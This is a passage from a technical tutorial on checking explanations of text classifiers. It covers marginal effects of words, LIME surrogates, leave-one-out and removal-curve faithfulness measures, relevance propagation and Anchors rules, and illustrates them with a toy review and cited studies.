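All of these averages are correct, but they measure different effects. The average of 0.342 is for removing "excellent" from the reviews that use it, and the average of 0.723 is for adding it to the others. The first average is the right check on an explanation's claim that "excellent" matters in the reviews where it occurs. If a report gives only "the average marginal effect of 'excellent'", readers can't tell which claim the number supports.

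Software can make this choice without the user noticing. The package by Löwe and colleagues leaves out every case already in the target category, because nothing would change there. To find the effect of rain on bicycle rentals, for example, it switches each dry day to rain and ignores the rainy days. With the toy documents, it would average over only {slow} and {} for a change to "present". For a change to "absent", it would average over the other two and return −0.342.

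Other fields also have to choose what to average over. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) gives separate names to a language attribute's average effect over a whole corpus and its average effect over the texts that have the attribute. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), on models of how social networks change, compares two averages from the same fitted model, one over the networks researchers observed and one over the intermediate networks the model implies. The second average can be noticeably larger if an effect matters mainly in the intermediate networks. Likewise, an average over real reviews can differ from an average over randomly masked copies of them.

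In a real corpus, the populations usually differ more than in the toy example, because most words are absent from most documents. If a word occurs in 1% of documents, 99% of the texts in an average over the whole corpus are ones into which the analyst inserted the word.

Statisticians sometimes calculate a marginal effect at the means, where every input has its average value. This does not work for documents because a document cannot contain a fraction of a word, and the average toy document would contain 0.25 of a "superb" and 0.75 of a "slow".

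### Where an inserted word goes

Inserting a word, unlike removing one, requires the analyst to choose a position for it. "Excellent" could go into "The service was slow" to make "The excellent service was slow" or "The service was excellent slow". The toy classifier treats both sentences alike, but a model that uses word order may respond to the praise of the service in the first or the broken grammar of the second. The analyst could try several grammatical positions and average the outputs, but the result would depend on how they chose the positions.

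Scholbeck and colleagues warn that effects become unreliable if the changed case lies outside the range of the training data. They suggest shortening the step until the case falls within that range. An analyst cannot insert a smaller amount of a word, but can choose another position or leave out documents with no suitable place for it. Leaving documents out changes the population, so a report should state how many were dropped.

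Another option is to replace a word instead of adding one. Changing "good service" to "excellent service" preserves the grammar, but it measures the effect of "excellent" relative to "good", which may be close to 0 for a classifier that responds strongly to both.

Even a grammatical edit changes more than the property of interest. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that a one-word edit to a prompt also alters its syntax and token statistics, so it compares the edit's effect with that of harmless edits. Suppose that inserting "excellent" before "service" raises the probability by 0.25 on average, and inserting "usual" in the same places raises it by 0.20. Most of the effect of "excellent" may then have nothing to do with praise.

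### Opposite signs and conditional averages

A word's average marginal effect can be close to 0 because the word never matters, or because its positive and negative effects cancel. Suppose "bad" occurs in 1,000 reviews. In 600 of them it is an ordinary criticism and lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.20. In the other 400 it occurs in "not bad" and raises the probability by 0.30. The average marginal effect is 0, although the average size, ignoring sign, is 0.24.

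This is one reason why Scholbeck and colleagues argue against summarising a nonlinear model with a single overall average. They propose conditional averages, calculated within groups of cases where the effect is similar. A decision tree finds the groups by recursive partitioning. Applied to a word, the procedure would be:

1. Measure the word's effect in each document.
2. Describe each document by properties that might influence the effect, such as whether "not" comes before the word, which other words occur, and how long the document is.
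3. Find the property that best splits the documents into two groups with similar effects within each group.
4. Split each group again in the same way, until no split is worthwhile or the groups become too small.
5. Average the effects in each final group.

In the example of "bad", one split on negation would give two averages, −0.20 and 0.30. In the toy documents, a split on "superb" would separate the effect of 0 from the other three, which average 0.710. On the log-odds scale, those three effects are each exactly 4, so no further split would be needed. On the probability scale, the tree might also split on "slow", but only because of the sigmoid.

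In the housing data, adding one room per dwelling raised the predicted median house price by $5,430 on average. The standard deviation of the effects was 68% of that average. A tree divided the districts into four groups. In one group of 113 districts, with relatively few rooms per dwelling and a small share of residents whom the dataset classes as "lower status", the average effect was $6,790 and the standard deviation was only 31% of that. The group's average therefore described its districts much better than the overall average described all the districts.

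The tree can separate documents only by the properties recorded in step 2. If negation isn't one of them, documents in which "bad" has opposite effects may stay in the same group. Choosing the properties is harder for text than for a table, which already has a fixed set of columns. For example, "not" two words before "bad" usually negates it, but it doesn't in "not only bad but overpriced". Trees are also unstable, so a slightly different set of documents can produce different groups. Scholbeck and colleagues reduce this problem by using a kind of tree that makes only statistically significant splits.

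### Partial dependence and regression on word counts

Partial dependence is the average output when an input is set to the same value in every case. In the toy documents, the average probability is 0.768 if all four contain "excellent" and 0.236 if none do. The difference, 0.532, equals the average marginal effect over all four documents. For a word that is either present or absent, partial dependence therefore gives the same overall effect, along with the two averages used to calculate it. Like the average marginal effect, it can hide opposite effects in different documents.

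Average marginal effects and partial dependence can give different results for word counts. An average marginal effect might add one "excellent" to each document's existing count, while partial dependence sets every document to the same count, then to another, and compares the average predictions. Scholbeck and colleagues show that the two differences are equal in general only if the output is linear in the input.

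If we regress the model's outputs on word counts, a word's coefficient can differ from its average marginal effect because it can include the effects of other words that occur with it. The classifier in the complaints example responds only to "unhappy", but it flags 95% of the messages with "refund" and about 0.6% of the others. A regression on "refund" alone would give the word a coefficient of 0.944, although its average marginal effect is 0. Adding "unhappy" to the regression would correct the error, but with a real classifier nobody knows in advance which words to add. The classifier may also respond to word order, which counts don't record.

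Regression is sometimes the only option, because the outcome comes from people instead of a model that can be rerun. Chiang (2018), in *Many Average Partial Effects*, reanalyses posts from an anonymous forum for economists. Alice Wu had used the posts to study how the forum's users write about women and men. The regression predicts whether a post is about a woman from the counts of 9,540 words, with explicitly gendered words excluded. "Average partial effect" is another name for the average marginal effect, here calculated as a derivative. The estimate for "adviser" was −0.141. At that rate, a post with one more "adviser" is about 14 percentage points less likely to be about a woman. "Supervisor" and "Nobel" both had estimates of −0.121.

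These numbers show which words are associated with posts about men, but not how a classifier would respond if someone deleted "adviser" from a post. A word's marginal effect also depends on which related words are in the regression. Chiang dropped "adviser" and "supervisor" in turn because the two might be highly correlated, and the remaining words were still jointly significant.

### Confidence intervals over documents

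If the documents are a random sample from the stated population, the usual 95% confidence interval for the average marginal effect is:

average ± t × (standard deviation of the effects / √n)

Here n is the number of documents, and t is about 2 for large samples. With 400 reviews, an average of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.30, the interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.15. It reflects the uncertainty from sampling the reviews, but not how the average would change if someone retrained the model. Even when the interval is narrow, the word can have large positive and negative effects in individual reviews.

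The formula also assumes the documents are independent. If the 400 reviews were ten near-identical copies of each of 40 reviews, the interval should run from about 0.02 to 0.22. Chiang's 46,502 posts came from 31,739 discussion threads, and posts in the same thread tend to resemble each other, so the method treats each thread as a unit when it estimates the uncertainty.

For the conditional average over the group of 113 districts, the formula gives an interval of roughly $6,400 to $7,200. This is probably too narrow, because the tree grouped these districts based on how similar their effects were, and the formula then used the same effects to measure the uncertainty. A user can avoid the problem by finding the groups in one half of the documents and estimating the averages in the other.

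When many words are tested, some intervals would miss the true value by chance, about 477 out of 9,540 separate 95% intervals. Chiang constructs wider intervals that are meant to contain the true values for a whole set of words at once with 95% probability. In simulations with strongly correlated inputs, that probability fell as low as 85%. This matters for text because related words often occur together.

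### Randomising the words in a prompt

Researchers can avoid correlated words and awkward insertions by writing the texts themselves from a template, with a slot for each piece of information that they can change without altering the rest. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, Fasching and Lelkes gave seven content moderation systems 1.3 million artificial sentences. Each combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hateful phrase, and some also incited hostility or harm. Because the sentences cover every combination, researchers can average the effect of swapping one group for another over otherwise identical sentences.

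When there are too many combinations to run, researchers can draw them at random. The standard summary is then the average marginal component effect, which comes from survey experiments where people choose between profiles. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the change in the probability that someone chooses a profile when one attribute changes, averaged over the joint distribution that the researchers set for the other attributes.

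Baig, Gillani and Ali applied this design to twelve large language models in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026). Each prompt described five invented hotels and asked the model to recommend one. They independently randomised each hotel's guest rating, price, other attributes and place in the list. Each model made 3,024 choices in the main experiment, spread over three types of traveller and nine wordings of the request. The table shows some of the effects, averaged over all the models.

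| Attribute | Effect on the probability of recommendation, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Top guest rating | +31.6 |
| High price | −30.0 |
| Environmental certificate | +11.6 |
| More reviews | +8.3 |
| Membership of a chain | −1.8 |
| Management replies to reviews | +0.1 |

With five hotels to choose from, the average probability of recommendation is 20%, so the first two effects are very large. The results were stable across the nine wordings, so they are less likely to depend on one particular phrase. But the effects varied between travellers and between models. The disadvantage of belonging to a chain was greatest for environmentally conscious couples and disappeared for business travellers. Being first in the list was worth only about $12 a night on average, but about ten times as much in one model.

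The effects here are averaged over invented hotels with unrelated attributes. On a real booking site, a high rating often goes with a high price. If price affects a model's choices less when the rating is high, its average effect would be smaller on real listings. The panel also included small and older models such as Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-4o-mini, so the numbers may not hold for newer assistants.

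### Effects in the model and in the world

A marginal effect measured on a model is a causal effect of the word on the model's output, because the analyst changes the word and reruns the model. It does not measure the word's effect on people or events. For example, deleting "unhappy" from a customer's message can stop a classifier from flagging it, but doesn't change how the customer feels. Löwe and colleagues caution that a model may have learned an association that exists because the outcome influences the input, or because something else influences both.

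Effects on people are harder to measure, because one reader cannot read the same text for the first time both with and without a word. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) therefore estimates average effects for texts with similar properties. This assumes that, among such texts, the presence of the feature is unrelated to how readers would respond with or without it. If a model always gives the same output for the same text, the analyst can observe its output both with and without the word and doesn't need that assumption.

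The two kinds of effect can differ greatly. In the hotel experiment, replies from management had no detectable effect on the models' recommendations, but Baig and colleagues cite evidence that hotels which start replying to reviews gain a better reputation among guests. A hotel that stopped replying because of the experiment could lose customers who read the reviews themselves.

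## Checking surrogate models and attribution scores

A prediction difference can refute an explanation only if the explanation implies a specific change in output when the same words are removed. LIME's scores imply such a change because they are the coefficients of a linear surrogate. If "excellent" has a coefficient of 0.3, deleting the word lowers the surrogate's output by 0.3. Attention weights and many gradient-based scores don't imply a change of a specific size. Researchers usually test them by comparing their rankings with leave-one-out scores, or by deleting the highest-scoring words and measuring how much the output changes.

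### How LIME treats a text

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the LIME software does with a text by default:

1. List the different words in the text, and let d be how many there are.
2. Draw a number s from 1 to d, with each equally likely, and pick s of the words at random.
3. Delete every occurrence of those words and run the classifier on what remains.
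4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 5,000 altered copies.
5. Give each copy a weight that is higher the closer it is to the original text.
6. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's probability from the words present, so that errors on copies with higher weights count for more.

The weight in step 5 depends only on the share of the different words that the copy keeps:

weight = exp(−D² / 2ν²), where D = 1 − √(share of words kept)

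The kernel width ν controls how quickly the weight falls. Its default is 0.25, which the software shows as 25 because it multiplies distances by 100. In the eight-word toy review, the weight is 0.97 for a copy missing one word, 0.50 for a copy missing four, and 0.04 for a copy missing seven.

Users normally see only the largest coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues set a limit of K words, select those words first, and then fit coefficients for them alone. Such an explanation implies that deleting any unlisted word would not change the prediction, which is also testable.

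### What a coefficient estimates

A simpler fit on the toy review makes it easier to see what a coefficient means. Only "excellent", "superb" and "slow" affect the toy classifier, and these three words have eight subsets, including the empty one. An unweighted linear fit to the classifier's outputs on all eight subsets gives "excellent" and "superb" a coefficient of 0.361 each and "slow" a coefficient of −0.130.

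In this fit, a coefficient is the word's average effect over all subsets of the other words. For "excellent", the four effects are 0.762, 0.684, 0 and 0, which average 0.361. The Shapley value, 0.368, averages the same effects with different weights.

LIME's own sampling and weights give different coefficients. With many copies of the eight-word review, Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas give 0.245 for each word of praise and −0.130 for "slow". The coefficients for praise are smaller because copies close to the complete review count for more, and most of those still contain the other word of praise. The five words that the classifier ignores get about 0.010 each, because a linear model can't represent "either word is enough" exactly and a little of the misfit goes into the coefficients of other words.

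Mardaoui and Garreau also prove that if a classifier returns 1 only when certain words are all present, LIME gives those words large coefficients and the others small ones. They prove that LIME's coefficients for a sum of two models are the sums of its coefficients for each, so its explanation of a random forest is the average of its explanations of the trees.

Their result is more mixed for linear classifiers that use TF-IDF values, which are higher for words that are frequent in the document and rare in the collection. These classifiers rescale each document's values so that their squares sum to 1. LIME's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 times the word's contribution to the output, meaning its weight in the classifier times its TF-IDF value. If only one word has a nonzero weight, deleting it lowers the output by exactly its contribution, so LIME overstates the effect by about 36%. This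 happens because rescaling raises the values of the remaining words whenever others are deleted. LIME can therefore give the correct sign and rank for a word but the wrong effect size, even when the classifier is linear.

The kernel width is a bigger problem. In one review, the coefficient for "came" was negative with a width of about 0.1 and positive with any width above 0.2. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width. Deleting "came" and rerunning the classifier can show which sign is right for that deletion, because the observed change doesn't depend on the width.

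### Predicting removals before measuring them

The predicted effect of removing several words is the sum of their coefficients. The table compares these predictions with the observed fall in the toy classifier's probability. A negative number means a rise.

| Words removed | Unweighted fit | LIME's default weights | Observed fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "excellent" | 0.361 | 0.245 | 0 |
| "slow" | −0.130 | −0.130 | −0.150 |
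| "excellent", "superb" | 0.723 | 0.490 | 0.684 |
| "excellent", "slow" | 0.231 | 0.115 | −0.150 |
| all three | 0.592 | 0.360 | 0.612 |

The unweighted fit is wrong about the effect of removing "excellent" but nearly right about the effect of removing both words of praise. LIME's default weights reduce the first error but increase the second. Both sets of coefficients predict that removing "excellent" and "slow" together makes the review look less positive, when it actually makes the review look more positive.

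The unweighted fit comes close partly by luck. The surrogate predicts a probability of 0.921 for the complete review, where the classifier gives 0.731, and 0.199 for the review without praise, where the classifier gives 0.047. Both predictions are too high by similar amounts, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of the error.

All of these removals were part of the unweighted fit, so a lack of data can't explain the failures. They come from the surrogate's linear form. With a real text there is also a risk of overfitting, where the surrogate matches the copies it was fitted to better than it predicts new ones. A fair test therefore needs removals that the fit did not use:

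1. Choose the test removals before fitting the surrogate. Include single words, pairs and larger sets.
2. Delete any copies with exactly those removals from the data for the fit.
3. Fit the surrogate and add up its coefficients to predict each change.
4. Make the same removals in the original text, with the same removal operator, and measure each change on the same scale as the coefficients.
5. Compare the predicted and observed changes in sign, rank and size.

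Step 2 matters most for short texts. If a text has 20 different words, about 250 of LIME's 5,000 copies lack exactly one word, so each word is the only one missing from about 12 copies.

A wrong sign is the most serious error, because the explanation then reverses a word's role. Signs mean little when the prediction barely changes, so it helps to set a minimum change in advance. Comparing ranks shows whether the explanation puts the most influential removals first. Comparing sizes is the strictest test, and it needs a baseline. If the surrogate's errors are no smaller than those from predicting no change, its coefficients are no better than that baseline as predictions.

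One measure of size is infidelity, which Sarpong and Commey describe as the mean squared error between predicted and observed changes:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − observed change)²

The average runs over whatever removals the user chooses, so an infidelity score means little without a description of them.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran an early test of joint removals. They trained several classifiers on reviews of books and DVDs and randomly declared a quarter of the features untrustworthy. They counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing all of those features changed it, and used LIME's linear model to guess which predictions would change. LIME was more accurate than the three alternatives on both datasets and for all four classifiers reported. This is good evidence that its coefficients carry information about joint removals. But the test compared only predicted classes,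 and LIME can guess the class correctly while making a large error in the probability.

### Rank correlation with leave-one-out scores

Scores that don't predict a change in the output can still be compared by rank. Kendall's correlation, written τ, looks at every pair of words and asks whether two sets of scores put the pair in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

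Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. A common version, τ-b, adjusts the denominator for ties, which are frequent in leave-one-out scores because many words score 0.

For the toy review, τ-b between the leave-one-out scores and the unweighted coefficients is 0.64. It falls to 0.28 if we use the absolute values of both, because "slow" then has the largest leave-one-out score but only the third-largest coefficient. Attention weights are never negative, so anyone comparing them with leave-one-out scores has to decide how to treat negative scores.

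This kind of comparison became common after *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) applied it to attention weights, which many people had read as a measure of each word's importance. Jain and Wallace calculated attention weights, gradients and leave-one-out scores for classifiers on several datasets. Attention weights correlated only weakly with the other two measures, which agreed better with each other.

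The correlation between attention and leave-one-out scores was about 0.375 higher on average for a simple feedforward network than for a bidirectional LSTM. This is probably because the LSTM's vector for a word also contains information about its neighbours, so attention to that vector is partly attention to the neighbours, while leave-one-out deletes only the word itself.

Jain and Wallace also searched for very different attention weights that would barely change the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search separated the weights from the parameters that compute them, although a trained network cannot vary the two independently. This objection does not affect the weak correlations that Jain and Wallace found. Both papers predate today's language models, so their numbers are mainly of historical interest.

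### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and removal curves

Another approach is to take the words an explanation ranks highest, remove or isolate them, and measure the output. Two such measures became standard through ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. If r is the set of chosen words:

- comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)
- sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is the joint prediction difference for r, the set of chosen words. A high value is good because it means the output falls a lot without those words. Sufficiency, despite its name, is better when low, because a low value means the chosen words alone preserve the output.

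| Chosen words in the toy review | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "excellent" | 0 | −0.150 |
| "excellent", "superb" | 0.684 | −0.150 |
| "slow" | −0.150 | 0.684 |

An explanation scores better on comprehensiveness when it lists all the redundant evidence. One word of praise is enough for a good sufficiency score, so sufficiency can't distinguish the first two rows. Leaving out evidence against the class also improves the sufficiency score. The value of −0.150 is negative because the praise alone gives a higher probability than the complete review.

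Both measures depend on the number of chosen words. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) avoids choosing one number by removing words one after another, highest score first, and averaging the fall in the output:

AOPC = [1 / (K + 1)] × Σ (f(x) − f(x without the top k words)), for k = 0 to K

This rewards rankings that make the output fall early and stay low. Some researchers also remove words in the opposite order, lowest score first. With a good ranking, the output should then stay high for as long as possible.

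In the toy review, the unweighted coefficients rank "excellent" and "superb" first. If "slow" goes third, as in a ranking by size, the falls are 0, 0, 0.684 and 0.612, and the AOPC is 0.324. Leave-one-out gives seven of the eight words a score of 0. If ties are broken by order in the text, "excellent", "food" and "and" are removed first, the output doesn't change, and the AOPC is 0. Leave-one-out scores lower than the surrogate, even though the test also removes words, because the test removes them cumulatively rather than one at a time.

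### Why relevance propagation departs from leave-one-out

Leave-one-out needs one run of the model per word, so researchers look for methods that need less computation and give similar scores. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs only one forward and one backward pass. It divides the model's output among the numbers in the layer before and repeats this with each share until it reaches the input, keeping the total the same at every layer.

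You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, trace two sources of error in this process, one of which is multiplication. Transformers multiply attention weights by other quantities computed from the text. A version of LRP called AttnLRP splits the product's share equally between the two factors, so the scores depend on the order of the calculation. For x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 and x₃ = 4, the product is 24, and the inputs receive 6, 6 and 12 if a network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes x₁(x₂x₃). Both orders compute the same function, and setting any input to 0 lowers the output by 24.

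The problem appeared in a test of two small networks for recognising handwritten digits, which computed the same function in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79, while leave-one-out scores were identical. The networks lacked the softmax that normalises attention weights in ordinary transformers, so the test doesn't measure how large this error is in a real text classifier.

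The softmax is the other source of error. AttnLRP treats it as approximately linear around the observed values, but removing a word can change those values a lot. To estimate this error, You and colleagues compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, an older version that bypasses the softmax by treating the attention weights as constants. They trained BERT to classify film reviews from SST, which has single sentences, and IMDb, which has much longer texts. For leave-one-out, they masked each token's attention and measured the change in the logit.

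The table gives each method's average Pearson correlation with the leave-one-out scores. Unlike Kendall's τ, Pearson correlation also reflects the relative sizes of the scores. The "gap" is the result for removing the lowest-scoring words first minus the result for removing the highest-scoring words first, so a larger gap is better.

| Method | SST, correlation | SST, gap | IMDb, correlation | IMDb, gap |
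|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers, and integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. On SST, bypassing the softmax more than doubled AttnLRP's correlation with leave-one-out. Bypassing it in one layer at a time showed that middle and later layers contributed most to this increase. On IMDb the correlation rose by only 0.01, so the softmax explains little of the disagreement on long reviews. You et al. suggest that longer texts contain more correlated features. Even with a correlation of 0.52, CP-LRP can't replace leave-one-out for measuring the effect of a particular word.

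### Scores that keep more words

A removal test can also favour an explanation because of the overall level of its scores. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this problem in two recent measures, soft sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness. Both tests remove words at random, with chances that depend on their scores, by setting their embeddings to zero. A word with a score of 0.7 has a 70% chance of being kept in the sufficiency test and a 70% chance of being removed in the comprehensiveness test.

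The expected share of words kept in the sufficiency test therefore equals the average score. A method that gives every word a high score keeps most of the text, so it preserves the output well whether or not it ranks the words correctly. Huang and Chan showed this on IMDb reviews with the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

| Source of the scores | Soft sufficiency (higher is better) | Expected number of words kept |
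|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.138 | 62 |
| Random numbers | 0.132 | 80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.089 | 18 |
| Attention | 0.052 | 17 |
| Value zeroing | 0.032 | 8 |

Random numbers did better than all six established methods in the comparison. Only Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, did better than random numbers, and it also kept far more words than the established methods did.

Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to the same power, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09 average 0.42, and raising them to the power 0.5 gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which average 0.6. The ranking of the words stays the same, and methods adjusted to the same target keep the same expected number of words. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and calculate the area under the resulting curve.

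After the correction, random numbers had the lowest average sufficiency across five datasets for both language models. The comprehensiveness results are less convincing, because random numbers still beat three established methods on one model and two on the other. Grad-ELLM had the best average on both models, but its lead on one came entirely from a single dataset of yes-or-no questions. Most methods beat random numbers only when the target was above about 0.5.

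The correction also changes the gaps between scores, so the test applies to an adjusted version of each explanation. That is acceptable for comparing rankings, but checking whether the original scores were the right size requires directly comparing predicted and observed changes.

### Preferences for certain words and positions

Some attribution methods favour particular words or positions even when neither helps predict the class. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested this with meaningless texts of 20 tokens, such as random sequences of full stops and commas. They assigned the two classes at random, so there was nothing to learn. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on 8,000 of these texts, ten times each with different random starting values. Both models performed at chance.

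Kamp and colleagues recorded which token each of six methods ranked highest. Without position bias, each position should rank highest about equally often. They measured the departure from this on a scale from 0 to 1. The plain gradient had the strongest position bias in most cases, reaching 0.66 for ModernBERT on full stops and commas, where LIME scored 0.07. ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT in 13 of 18 comparisons, but more bias towards particular tokens in 15 of 18.

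In a more natural test, each text had three sentences, and either all of them contained a causal statement or none did. Every set of three appeared in all six orders, so no position was more informative than another. Both models classified these texts almost perfectly. For BERT, the methods still tended to pick a word from the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not detect the bias on the meaningless texts. Comprehensiveness was between 0 and 0.01 for all methods, and sufficiency was between −0.07 and 0. Kamp and colleagues conclude that these measures are unsuitable for finding such biases in models that have failed to learn their task.

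The near-zero comprehensiveness values show that deleting the top-ranked token hardly changes the output, as one would expect from a model that learned nothing. A ranking always puts some token first, even if every effect is negligible. Reporting the size of the prediction difference along with the rank would show when the top-ranked token has almost no effect.

Training on random labels also doesn't guarantee that a model ignores position. The network may still respond slightly more to its first token, in which case attribution scores that show this bias are correct. This can't explain all of the bias, because the methods gave different results for the same trained networks. Prediction differences for each position would help separate bias in the network from bias in the attribution method.

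### The circularity objection

Leave-one-out is itself an attribution method, with its own removal operator, and it gives redundant words a score of 0. *Order in the Court* (2021) uses the phrase "agreement as evaluation" for the practice of judging a method by its correlation with another one. On this view, a high correlation with leave-one-out shows that a method resembles it, and a low one may only show that the method measures something different. Sarpong and Commey similarly state that disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods make the same choices, including how to represent an absent word and which changes to consider.

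Infidelity makes the objection precise, because a formula gives the scores with the lowest possible infidelity for any chosen set of removals. If the set contains only single-word removals, those scores are the leave-one-out scores, and their infidelity is exactly 0. The choice of removals therefore determines which scores do best. The table shows this for the toy review, using either single removals of the three words that matter or all seven combinations of those words.

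| Scores for "excellent", "superb" and "slow" | Infidelity, single removals | Infidelity, all seven removals |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out: 0, 0, −0.150 | 0 | 0.150 |
| Unweighted fit: 0.361, 0.361, −0.130 | 0.087 | 0.079 |
| Best for all seven: 0.266, 0.266, −0.225 | 0.049 | 0.048 |
| No effect: 0, 0, 0 | 0.007 | 0.130 |

Leave-one-out is perfect on single removals but does worse than predicting no change when the test includes all seven.

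The table also shows the error that comes from assuming linearity. Infidelity adds up the scores of the removed words, as though each word had a fixed effect. No set of three scores can predict the effects of all seven removals from the toy review, so even the best scores have an infidelity of 0.048. An attribution can fail this test because its scores are badly chosen or because no list of scores could describe the model. Comparing its infidelity with the lowest possible value helps tell these cases apart.

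Different measures can also rank the same methods differently. In the SST results of You and colleagues, CP-LRP agrees much better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP does, but AttnLRP has the larger gap between removal orders. Reporting only one of these measures could therefore make either method look better, depending on the measure chosen.

Those results also limit the objection. Leave-one-out came third on SST, and on IMDb its gap was less than half that of either version of LRP. It would have come first if removal curves only measured resemblance to leave-one-out. A removal curve measures the effect of removing many words together, which can't be calculated from the effects of removing each word alone.

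### Ways around the objection

A prediction difference can be treated as the measured response to one change, rather than as the correct importance of a word. If LIME's coefficients imply that deleting "excellent" lowers the probability by 0.245, and the probability stays the same, then the coefficients were wrong about that deletion. We can conclude this without assuming that leave-one-out is the best explanation. The check applies only to explanations that imply how the deletion will change the probability, which a Shapley value does not.

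Testing several removal sizes reduces the influence of any one size. Reporting results separately for single words, pairs and larger sets is best, because an average would hide that the toy surrogate's error is large for "excellent" alone but small for both words of praise together.

Explanation methods can also be tested on models whose correct explanation is known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review, then checked how many of those words a ten-word explanation recovered. LIME found over 90% on average. A greedy method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing one word often didn't change the prediction. The test measures only whether an explanation includes the right words, without penalising extra ones or checking the sizes of the scores. Success on a small tree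 also doesn't guarantee success on a neural network.

A related check replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers. The attribution scores should change substantially, because the network has lost what it learned. Sarpong and Commey report that guided backpropagation, a gradient-based method for images, failed this check. Passing is necessary but not sufficient, since a method can respond to the weights and still describe them badly.

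The last option is to retrain the model, as in ROAR ("remove and retrain"). Researchers mask the highest-scoring words in every text, train a new model on the masked texts and measure its accuracy. They compare this with the accuracy of a model retrained after masking the same share of words at random. If the scores identify informative words, accuracy should fall further than with random masking. The new model was trained on masked texts, so unfamiliar input is no longer a likely reason for the fall.

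Redundancy causes a different problem here. Suppose someone deletes "unhappy" from every message in the complaints example and trains a new classifier on the original classifier's labels. The new classifier can use "refund" instead and still be right on 99% of the messages. The small loss of accuracy would suggest that "unhappy" hardly matters, although the original classifier relies on nothing else. A variant called Recursive ROAR recalculates the scores on the new model after each round of masking, then masks more words and retrains. It would mask "refund" in the second round, so accuracy would eventually fall.

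Both versions test whether an attribution method finds information that a model can learn from the data. This makes them useful for choosing between attribution methods, if there is enough computing power, but not for checking a single explanation of a classifier already in use.

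## Checking rule-based explanations

A rule such as "if 'excellent', then positive" implies that a text with "excellent" stays positive when its other words change. It implies nothing about texts without "excellent", so a prediction difference of 0 for the word doesn't contradict the rule, although it would contradict a LIME coefficient of 0.3. Checking a rule requires changing the words outside its condition, to test whether the condition is sufficient for the class, and removing words from the condition, to test whether they are necessary for it.

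### How Anchors finds a rule

Anchors looks for a small set of words with high precision on altered copies of one text, in which each word outside the set has a 50% chance of being removed. The official software replaces each removed word with an unknown-word token by default (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023, *A Sea of Words*).

A set qualifies if its precision is at least 0.95. The method was designed to choose the qualifying set with the highest coverage, which is the share of texts that contain the whole set. Computing coverage takes a lot of computation, and often no collection of texts is available, so the software searches for the shortest qualifying set instead, because short sets tend to occur in more texts.

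The toy review "Excellent food and superb wine, but slow service" is positive as long as at least one word of praise remains. We can therefore calculate the precision of each set exactly and compare it with the prediction difference for the same words.

| Words | Precision if kept | Prediction difference if removed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.75 | |
| "food" | 0.75 | 0 |
| "slow" | 0.75 | −0.150 |
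| "excellent" | 1 | 0 |
| "superb" | 1 | 0 |
| "excellent", "superb" | 1 | 0.684 |

Keeping "excellent" guarantees a positive prediction, but removing it doesn't change the prediction because "superb" remains. The rule and the prediction difference of 0 are both correct because "excellent" is sufficient but not necessary for a positive prediction.

"Slow" has the largest single prediction difference, but keeping it gives the same precision as keeping nothing. If a user lowered the threshold to 0.7, the rule "if 'slow', then positive" would qualify, although the word counts against the positive class. A rule's precision is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it to the precision for keeping nothing. "Excellent" raises precision by 0.25 above this baseline.

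Choosing by coverage would favour "excellent" over "superb", because their coverage is 50% and 25% in the four toy documents used for marginal effects. But the two rules are equally short, so the software could return either.

### Many rules for one confident prediction

The baseline is high whenever a text contains a lot of evidence for its class. Suppose a review had five different words of praise, and the toy classifier treated them all like "excellent". At least one would remain in 96.9% of the copies (1 − 1/2⁵), so any single word, even "food", would qualify as an anchor.

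Lopardo and colleagues found signs of this with real reviews. They proved that, for a linear classifier, an idealised version of Anchors adds words in a fixed order that depends on each word's coefficient multiplied by its inverse document frequency, which is higher for rarer words. They measured how well the software's anchors matched this order using Jaccard similarity, the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. For a neural network, they used gradients in place of the coefficients.

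| Classifier and reviews | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, all positive reviews | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Logistic regression, probability below 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
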